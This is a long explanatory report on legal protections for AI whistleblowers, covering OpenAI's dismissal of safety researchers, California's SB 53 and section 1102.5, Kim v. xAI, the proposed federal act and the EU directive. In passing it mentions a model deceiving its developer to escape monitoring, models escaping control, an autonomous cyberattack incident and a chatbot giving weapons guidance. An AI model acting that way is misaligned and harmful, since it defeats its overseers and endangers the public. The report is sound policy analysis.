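| How the security team chose whose phones to check | It started with critics | It checked everyone who knew about the Astra design | It checked widely and found that such contacts were common |
| Managers' answers when the three asked for permission | Approval that OpenAI later ignored | Refusal, or no request | Approval from some managers and objections from others |
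| Contents of the messages and documents | Little that was sensitive | Design details or other secrets | Material that could reasonably count as either |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department, the record of the opened email and her message to the executive should all be dated. Checking Korbak's and Balesni's accounts would depend more on what their managers remember and whether anyone put approvals in writing. Greenblatt could describe his side of the chats, but his copies of the disappearing messages would also be gone.

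### Whether the law protects disclosure to an outside safety group

If the three researchers shared safety information outside OpenAI, they may have had little legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, commented before the researchers had given their account. He said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what they had shared or with whom. He wrote that the law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press.

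Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and Nolan quotes him as adding that "IMO it probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock also stressed that this did not make the dismissals right or acceptable.

Bullock's quoted comment does not explain why he opposes such protection, but there is a plausible case for his view. A government agency has legal duties and answers to the public, whereas a private group may be unable to keep a secret and may not be obliged to act on a warning. If the law protected disclosure to any organisation that called itself a safety group, an employee could choose a careless recipient or one with ties to a competitor. A developer might respond by telling its safety staff less.

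The argument for protecting disclosures to outside experts is that an official who receives a warning about a model's chain of thought may need METR or Redwood to explain whether it matters. An employee may also need to consult an outside specialist before she knows whether there is anything to report. Lawmakers could meet part of Bullock's objection by protecting only disclosures to approved evaluators that accept duties of confidentiality. This rule would not help someone who told a friend at another organisation, but it would cover disclosures to the people best able to judge a technical warning.

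The distinction between internal and external disclosure affects each researcher differently. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If he raised a danger with them and OpenAI fired him for it, his internal report might be protected even though his conversations with outsiders were not. Korbak's contact with METR is harder to classify because OpenAI had invited METR in. He could argue that he was doing his job and made no unauthorised disclosure, but that would not make him a whistleblower. Wang's email access would not count as a disclosure unless she passed on what she had read.

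An employer in California can normally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so a dismissal under a vague or unfair rule can be lawful. To win a retaliation claim, a researcher would have to connect the dismissal to a protected report, and proof that OpenAI disliked contact with METR might not be enough. California's newer law for frontier AI employees adds protections for some reports about risk, but under that law, too, protection depends partly on who receives the report.

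### The claimed chilling effect

The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they had before. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with safety groups could be next, without learning why. OpenAI disputes this and gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company did not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

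The researchers were well placed to hear from worried colleagues, but they also had an interest in showing that their dismissal had done wider harm. Better evidence would come from changes in behaviour, such as fewer conversations between OpenAI staff and outside evaluators, fewer safety reports or more requests to speak anonymously. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, possibly because it feared losing access, but an evaluator would also have ordinary reasons to stay out of a client's personnel dispute.

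The lack of explanation probably makes any chilling effect worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 employees regularly talk to outside safety groups and the company fires three of them without giving a reason. The others might each put their own risk at 10%. For an employee with $1,500,000 to lose, like the one in the simple model of the decision to report, that is an expected loss of $150,000. If the company explained that it had fired the three for sending out design details, an employee who never did so could put her risk close to zero, and the dismissals would frighten only people who might send out such details.

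OpenAI may have had good reasons to say little in public, since a detailed charge could reveal the secret it wanted to protect or intrude on other employees' privacy. But Korbak says the company also gave him nothing in writing. Neither reason would explain this, because he would already know the information he had allegedly mishandled. More likely, OpenAI was concerned that a written explanation could be used against it in court. Such legal caution is common, but it leaves the employee unable to answer the charge and his colleagues unable to learn from it.

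The phone checks could also deter people outside OpenAI from talking to employees, because a company that reads an employee's private chat also reads the other person's messages. An outside researcher who talks to a friend at an AI company must now consider that the company's security team may see the conversation, and that the friend may lose their job over it.

### The researchers' recommendations

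Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow the auditors' access.
- It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. As long as safety depends on reading a model's reasoning, neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with changes that make this harder.
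- It should publicly support open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The research leader wrote in a memo that the company agreed "strongly". Agreeing was easy for OpenAI, and the three requests differ in how much they would require of the company.

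If the reports about Astra are right, its design improves performance by making the model's reasoning less visible. Keeping the promise to preserve monitorability could therefore mean giving up a better model while competitors build one. Agreement in principle is not enough to predict what OpenAI would do in that position. Outside auditors could check whether it kept the promise if they had enough access to compare new models with older ones.

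Clear rules for outside contacts would be much less burdensome. A useful policy would list the organisations employees may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the managers who can approve exceptions. It would specify whether staff may use private phones and disappearing messages. It would also protect employees from punishment for conversations that a manager approved, even if the company later regrets the approval. Without that protection, an employee in Korbak's position would still depend on how the security team judged the conversation afterwards.

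### The reaction of lawmakers

As soon as the dismissals became public, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls to slow AI development with the alleged firing of people hired to make it safe.

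Congressman Greg Casar had already been pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents. In letters available from his office, he complained that both companies were unwilling to give members of Congress the information they had requested, and gave them until 15 September to reply.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals, asking 11 sets of questions and requesting answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested that Altman promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

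The question about other dismissals is the most useful for distinguishing the three explanations, because the answer could show a pattern. It would be more useful still if the lawmakers also asked about employees who broke the same rules and kept their jobs. The promise they requested would protect more disclosures than the law Bullock described if it covered those made to private groups. It would also need limits, since OpenAI could hardly promise to keep an employee who gave a model's design to a competitor and claimed it was safety information.

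The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar did not mention these warnings. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are right, the employees had identified a real weakness, and warning executives internally did not get it fixed in time. Experiences like that give staff a reason to seek help from outside experts.

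Casar and his colleagues also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They wrote that the company had paused training, testing and tool use for those models.

Twenty members of the minority party cannot force a company to answer their questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers, and he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals. His inquiry concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks from the company's models, so it may not cover why OpenAI fired three employees. But current staff can report what they know about those incidents to his office, and according to Bullock, the law can protect a report to the government when it would not protect the same report to METR.

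## California's law for frontier AI employees and the proposed federal act

An employee in California who reports a danger at an AI company can rely on two state laws. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects reports of lawbreaking in any industry. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, adds protection for some reports about the most capable models, even when the danger involves no lawbreaking. A bill in Congress would protect AI workers in every state.

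### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 followed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and reliant on transparency. Most of the law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its whistleblower rules form a separate chapter of the Labor Code and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The rules apply to frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

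SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or damage, a loss of control that hurts somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

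- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

The transparency rules also require a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and they prohibit any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The first requirement closes part of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out, because a large developer now breaks California law if it releases a model in breach of its published framework.

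The definition of catastrophic risk is much stricter. A risk must meet all of these conditions:

1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of equity does not count.
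4. In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The statute also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A chatbot that encouraged 60 users in separate conversations to harm themselves would not meet the definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

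Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise this threshold and discuss OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The incident was a cyberattack without human oversight, but a break-in at one company is unlikely to injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Had an employee predicted the attack, SB 53 would have protected her warning of danger only if she reasonably believed that the same weakness could lead to harm on that scale.

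A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or private safety groups, a gap that drew attention after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 partly fills the second gap by protecting reports of lawbreaking to any government agency.

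Frontier developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent these reports or those that section 1102.5 protects. This rule would have outlawed the parts of OpenAI's old exit agreement that could keep safety staff from reporting to the authorities. But a company could still forbid criticism in the press, as long as the contract left its staff free to use the official channels.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. When an employee files a report, the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This avoids one fault of the hotline that Saunders described, in which a single board member could suppress a complaint. But anonymity is hard to preserve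 in a small team. If only three people know about a failed test, a manager who reads the report can probably guess who wrote it.

An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can recover attorney's fees. She can also ask a court for an injunction that stops the company from dismissing her, or makes it take her back, while the case continues. To get one, she only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. It could matter more to her than money, because if she keeps her job, her equity continues to vest and, if she is on a work visa, she can usually stay in the country.

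The attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks the transparency rules, but that penalty does not apply to retaliation.

### People SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 covers only employees, so it does not protect a freelance red-teamer or a METR evaluator. It also leaves out most of a developer's own staff. An engineer who trains models may be the first to notice a dangerous ability, but she may not be covered if assessing that danger isn't part of her job. An assistant who reads a memo ordering staff to hide a failed test would almost certainly not be covered.

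Two arguments for this limit are that safety staff are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk and that a narrow group is easier to inform of its rights. But because the employer writes the job descriptions, a company could weaken its employees' protection, deliberately or not, by giving formal responsibility for risk to a small team while many others do related work.

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact for everyone else. An engineer without safety duties is therefore protected if she reports that her company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, since that violates the law, but she has no similar protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

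### Section 1102.5 and the contributing-factor test

Section 1102.5 protects all employees, whatever their duties. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation, but she does not need to be right. The section also forbids employers from retaliating against an employee because they expect her to report.

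Section 1102.6 sets out who must prove what:

1. The employee shows that it is more likely than not that her protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. It need not be the main reason.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported.

SB 53 uses nearly the same words for its own cases.

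The California Supreme Court confirmed how the test works in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours no customer had ordered, so that PPG could avoid buying it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance.

A federal trial court ruled for PPG using the McDonnell Douglas test, which comes from a 1973 discrimination case. Under that test, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the employee must prove it is a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that section 1102.6 applies instead. An employee can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as her report also contributed to the firing and the employer cannot prove it would have fired her anyway.

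Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an employee's report contributed to her dismissal and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. The law does not define clear and convincing evidence as a percentage, but assume it means 75%. The employee wins, because she only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, while the company has to reach 75%. If the company also only had to show that its claim was more likely than not, it would win. She would probably also lose under the McDonnell Douglas test if her poor performance was real.

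### Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He says the company fired him for warning about its chatbot, Grok, and in June 2026 he sued xAI and its current owner, SpaceX. The account below comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed, and its claims remain allegations:

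- In December 2024 xAI promoted Kim to lead research tools under its co-founder Jimmy Ba. That month Kim complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources.
- In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He repeated the warning in July and proposed stronger tests.
- In July, after Grok had praised Hitler on X, he moved full-time to the safety team. He found that the model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups.
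- In August he sent a report on this to the legal department. Ba received a copy.
- On Friday 12 September he briefed Musk on the project. Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models.
- On Monday 15 September Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim had planned to present the work to xAI's leadership that week.

Kim cannot rely on SB 53. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, two weeks after the dismissal, and its whistleblower rules took effect three months later. Even if it had been in force, the law might have helped him only in part. He would most clearly have been a covered employee after he joined the safety team in July, and while his warnings about biological weapons might have fit the definition of catastrophic risk, racial bias in a chatbot does not.

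His main claim therefore depends on section 1102.5, and he must show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law. This may be the hardest part of his case, because a warning that Grok could help somebody make anthrax describes a danger but not necessarily a crime. The complaint cites a federal statute on spreading information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but the relevant part applies when the person spreading the information knows that the recipient intends to use it for a violent crime, which a chatbot company would rarely know. The complaint also quotes a California provision that AI "should" not discriminate, which reads more like a statement of principle than a prohibition.

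Consumer protection law looks more promising. Kim says he believed that xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. His August report would be strong evidence if it raised this point, because it would show what he thought before he had any reason to sue. Ba and Musk already knew about some of Grok's behaviour, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a report can count as a disclosure even if the recipient already has the information.

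Kim would then have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The timing supports him, since Ba fired him one working day after he briefed Musk and within weeks of the written report. Kim also alleges that Ba had called AI safety useless and said "AI will kill us all anyway". According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that evening and said afterwards that Ba had kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Shifting explanations can suggest that an employer is hiding the real reason, but Kim heard about this conversation second-hand, so Hendrycks's testimony would be important.

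Other facts help xAI. The company kept Kim for nine months after his first complaints and let him work on safety full-time. Kim himself says that Musk wanted proper safety testing. The complaint also suggests other motives for the firing. Ba may have resented Kim's access to Musk, and Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Under the contributing-factor test, however, Kim can still win if his reports were only one of several reasons xAI fired him.

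If he got that far, xAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. Bad performance reviews from before his complaints would help, as would an earlier decision to close the project for lack of money. Merely saying that the project was not working out would be much weaker evidence. If Ba meant that he disliked the project's findings about Grok, that reason would not be independent of the report.

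Kim is also suing under section 98.6 of the Labor Code. Since 2024 that section has included a rebuttable presumption in the employee's favour when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected act. Kim's dismissal came well within 90 days of his August report.

The companies' side is largely missing. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim repeated his claims at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, where a SpaceX manager said she did not know about the incident. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, afterwards told journalists she believed the manager was lying under oath. Kang mentions no answer to the suit and no ruling. The manager works in government relations, and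 the dismissal happened before SpaceX bought xAI, so she may not have known the details.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no computing threshold and covers almost any employer, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis as well as to a frontier developer.

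The bill protects reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security would probably have qualified, but the document he shared with outside researchers would not, because the bill only protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them.

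In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin explains that whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill itself requires slightly more than good faith. An employee must reasonably believe she is reporting a violation or vulnerability, so an honest but baseless fear would not be enough.

The table compares the two Californian laws with the bill.

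| Report | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher warns a federal agency of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Engineer without safety duties gives the same warning | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Engineer without safety duties tells California's attorney general that the company broke SB 53's transparency rules | No | Yes | Usually not, because this is state law |
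| Independent contractor reports a breach of federal AI rules to a federal agency | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluator's employee reports a developer's breach of federal law to a federal agency | No | Only against retaliation by the evaluator | Only against retaliation by the evaluator |
| Employee tells a journalist | No | No | No |

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The procedure and burdens of proof would come from a federal law that protects airline whistleblowers, which also uses the contributing-factor test. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

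The bill allows up to six years for the court case but sets no separate deadline for the Department of Labor complaint that must come first. The airline law's 90-day limit on such complaints would probably apply, so someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim.

Under the bill, a worker who wins her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of court. The bill would also ban blacklisting and protect people after they leave a job, which is useful in an industry with so few employers.

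The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that signed a letter supporting the bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored a House version, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office. But BillTrack50 shows no action in the Senate since the bill went to committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

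In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add almost the same text to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

### The amendments AIWI proposes

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, wants Congress to pass the bill but considers parts of it too weak. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) sets out AIWI's proposed changes.

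They object most strongly to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately to a danger. The federal law for government employees protects disclosure of a substantial and specific danger without this condition. Under S. 1792, a worker would have to show that she reasonably saw a danger and reasonably thought the response was inadequate. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. The phrase is also a problem for a first warning, since a company can hardly have failed to respond to a danger it has not heard about. Deleting the phrase would be a simple fix.

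Gitau and colleagues also want a presumption of retaliation, modelled on California's rule, when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report. This would help workers who cannot see the employer's internal messages and have little evidence except timing. A worker who expects a bad review might file a weak report to gain some protection, but the employer could rebut the presumption with records that predate the report. An employer could also wait until the 90 days had passed before retaliating. The worker would then lose the presumption but could still use the contributing-factor test.

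The proposal would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew or did not renew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report. If the worker produced credible evidence that this had put her immigration status at risk, the government would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while her case continued. The main advantage is the timing, because a worker who wins her case after three years gains little if she had to leave the country in the first few months.

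The bill does not mention equity, and courts disagree about when employees can recover unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They want the bill to state explicitly that double back pay includes equity.

The invented employee from the simple model of the decision to report shows how much this matters. She earns $300,000 a year and would lose $1,200,000 in unvested equity. If she spent a year without work and did not return to her job, double back pay would bring her $600,000 and leave $900,000 of her loss uncovered. Even if she were certain to win, the right-hand side of the formula would be 0.4 × $900,000 + $50,000, or $410,000. That is slightly more than the $400,000 benefit she expects, so she would stay silent. If double back pay included the equity, a win would bring her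 $3,000,000, and an even chance of winning would, on average, offset her whole loss.

AIWI proposes several other changes:

- Protection for outside evaluators and anyone else to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.
- Protection for reports that a company has broken a state's AI laws.
- A ban on contracts that discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked.
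- Injunctions that let workers keep their jobs during a case.
- Fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately.
- Protection for going public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

The history of financial whistleblower law supports the change for evaluators. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies. Gitau and colleagues cite figures from Grassley's office showing that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act. Many failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. AI evaluators could face the same problem because the developer they check is not their employer.

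The proposed fine would affect the company's decisions more than the worker's. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, it could reach $50 million, compared with $600,000 in double back pay for the hypothetical employee. But a per-violation fine that grows with revenue may be hard to justify for a minor act of retaliation by one manager, and Congress might choose a smaller percentage.

### Objections to protecting AI whistleblowers

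Employers may fear frivolous claims. A worker who expects to lose her job for poor performance could describe an ordinary disagreement as a safety report, and the company would have to spend money defending itself. The contributing-factor test adds to this worry because it makes cases easier to bring. But the worker must still show that her belief was reasonable, and a company with good records can prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The penalty for bad faith is weak, since the airline law lets the Department of Labor award an employer no more than $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous complaint. A higher limit for proven bad faith would partly address this concern without deterring honest workers.

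Leaks of security details are a more serious concern. A report about a flaw in the protection of model weights could help someone steal them. California reduces this risk by exempting employees' reports from its public records law and requiring the attorney general to weigh trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. S. 1792 limits who can receive a report, but the list includes all 535 members of Congress, and the bill sets no rules for how they should store or share it. Sending technical reports to a single secure office would be safer.

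AIWI's proposal on going public would increase the danger. It excludes classified information, but a private company's security flaws are usually not classified. The proposal would be safer if it also excluded details that could help an attacker. A worker could then tell the public that a company had ignored a flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

The complaint that existing law is enough is partly right in California, where Kim can use the contributing-factor test without a federal act and SB 53 protects safety staff who warn of catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues reply that there is no general federal whistleblower law for private employees, and that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. A worker in Texas who reports a dangerous but legal model therefore has little protection under existing law. Even in California, the federal bill would add protection for contractors,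 staff without safety duties, and warnings about dangers below the 50-person threshold.

### New York and the federal bills of autumn 2026

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes transparency duties similar to California's but has no whistleblower rules of its own. Workers there can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or public body. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in some ways, because it sets no minimum number of casualties and applies regardless of a worker's duties. Workers usually have to try to raise the matter with their employer before going to the authorities.

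Congress could weaken state protections through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft also contains whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than those in Grassley's bill.

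SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. A broad federal override of state AI laws could remove both its protection for reports of danger and its safety duties. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is not an AI law, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it. If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could avoid this gap by exempting their whistleblower provisions or passing S. 1792 at the same time.

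Pressure for federal legislation grew in September 2026. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

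Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that one proposal under discussion would require AI companies to demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Such a duty could help whistleblowers even if it did not mention retaliation. A company that skipped a basic safety test might then be breaking federal law, and an employee in California who reported it to the government could rely on section 1102.5.

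## The European Union's whistleblower directive applied to AI

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum protections for people who learn through their work that an organisation is breaking EU law in certain areas. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its approach is broader than that of American whistleblower laws, which cover AI workers unevenly, depending on their job, their state and what they report.

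A directive sets goals that member states must achieve through their own laws. A worker in Germany therefore relies mainly on the German law that puts the directive into effect. Member states may offer more protection than the directive requires, but not less.

### Who has protection

The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also covers former workers, as well as job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. It protects all of these people regardless of nationality.

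The directive protects some people connected to the person who reports. They include "facilitators", who help the reporter in confidence, and colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work. It also covers organisations that the reporter owns or works for, which matters for third-party evaluators. If an evaluator's employee reported a developer and the developer cancelled the evaluator's contract in revenge, the cancellation would count as retaliation. The proposed American act would not cover such a cancellation.

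The directive does not protect ordinary users or bystanders. The European Union reasons in the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, that they do not depend on the organisation for work. An incident reporter who loses her chatbot account after complaining therefore has no claim. An independent red-teamer who tests chatbots in her spare time probably has none either, but a self-employed researcher who deals with the developer through her work has a better case.

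### What a reporter must believe

To be protected, a reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the breach may be very likely rather than actual. She keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake, and her motives are irrelevant. Unsubstantiated rumours do not qualify, nor does information that is already fully public.

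A breach can also be an act that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. This could help AI workers if a company finds a technical way around a safety duty.

### Internal reports, external reports and going public

Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. The person or department in charge must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Member states must also name authorities that accept external reports. These authorities have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases.

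A worker may go straight to an authority without telling her employer first. Going public is harder. She has protection if at least one of these conditions applies:

- She reported to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
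- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably not work, for example because the company could destroy evidence.

An unanswered internal report alone does not meet the first condition. The employee in Saunders's example, who goes to a journalist after 30 days without an internal answer, would normally have to report to an authority as well.

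### What the protection consists of

The directive forbids any form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, bad references, harassment, blacklisting, cancelled contracts, damage to a person's reputation on social media and referral to a psychiatrist.

Only authorised staff may know a whistleblower's identity unless she agrees to share it. An investigation or court case can require its disclosure, but the authority must normally warn her first and explain its reasons in writing. Member states decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. An anonymous whistleblower whose identity is later revealed has the same protection as any other whistleblower.

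The directive's burden of proof favours the worker more than California's contributing-factor test does. The worker has to show only that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. If a company dismisses an employee six months after her report without giving a reason, and neither side has documents about the decision, she wins under the directive unless the company can justify the dismissal, whereas in California she would have to rely on the timing to show that her report contributed to it.

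A reporter is also immune from claims that she broke an NDA or revealed a trade secret, as long as she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The immunity also covers how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. No contract can remove these rights, so OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a European employee from reporting a breach to an authority. But the directive would not have freed her to criticise the company's strategy in an interview, because bad strategy is not a breach of EU law.

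Member states must provide full compensation and access to interim relief, meaning temporary court orders while a case continues. The directive does not mention equity, so national courts would have to decide whether full compensation includes unvested shares. Workers can also get free, independent advice on their rights.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. The act has no whistleblower system of its own. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the act's general start date.

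A week earlier, the EU had amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments left Article 87 unchanged. They did not move the article's start date either, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

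But the amendments temporarily reduced what workers can report. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, companies are not legally required to follow these rules. The delay affects staff at frontier developers less, because the duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

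The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the act. For the AI systems it supervises, the office can now inspect companies, demand access to the systems and order companies to keep documents. Such an order could stop a company from deleting the evidence behind an employee's report.

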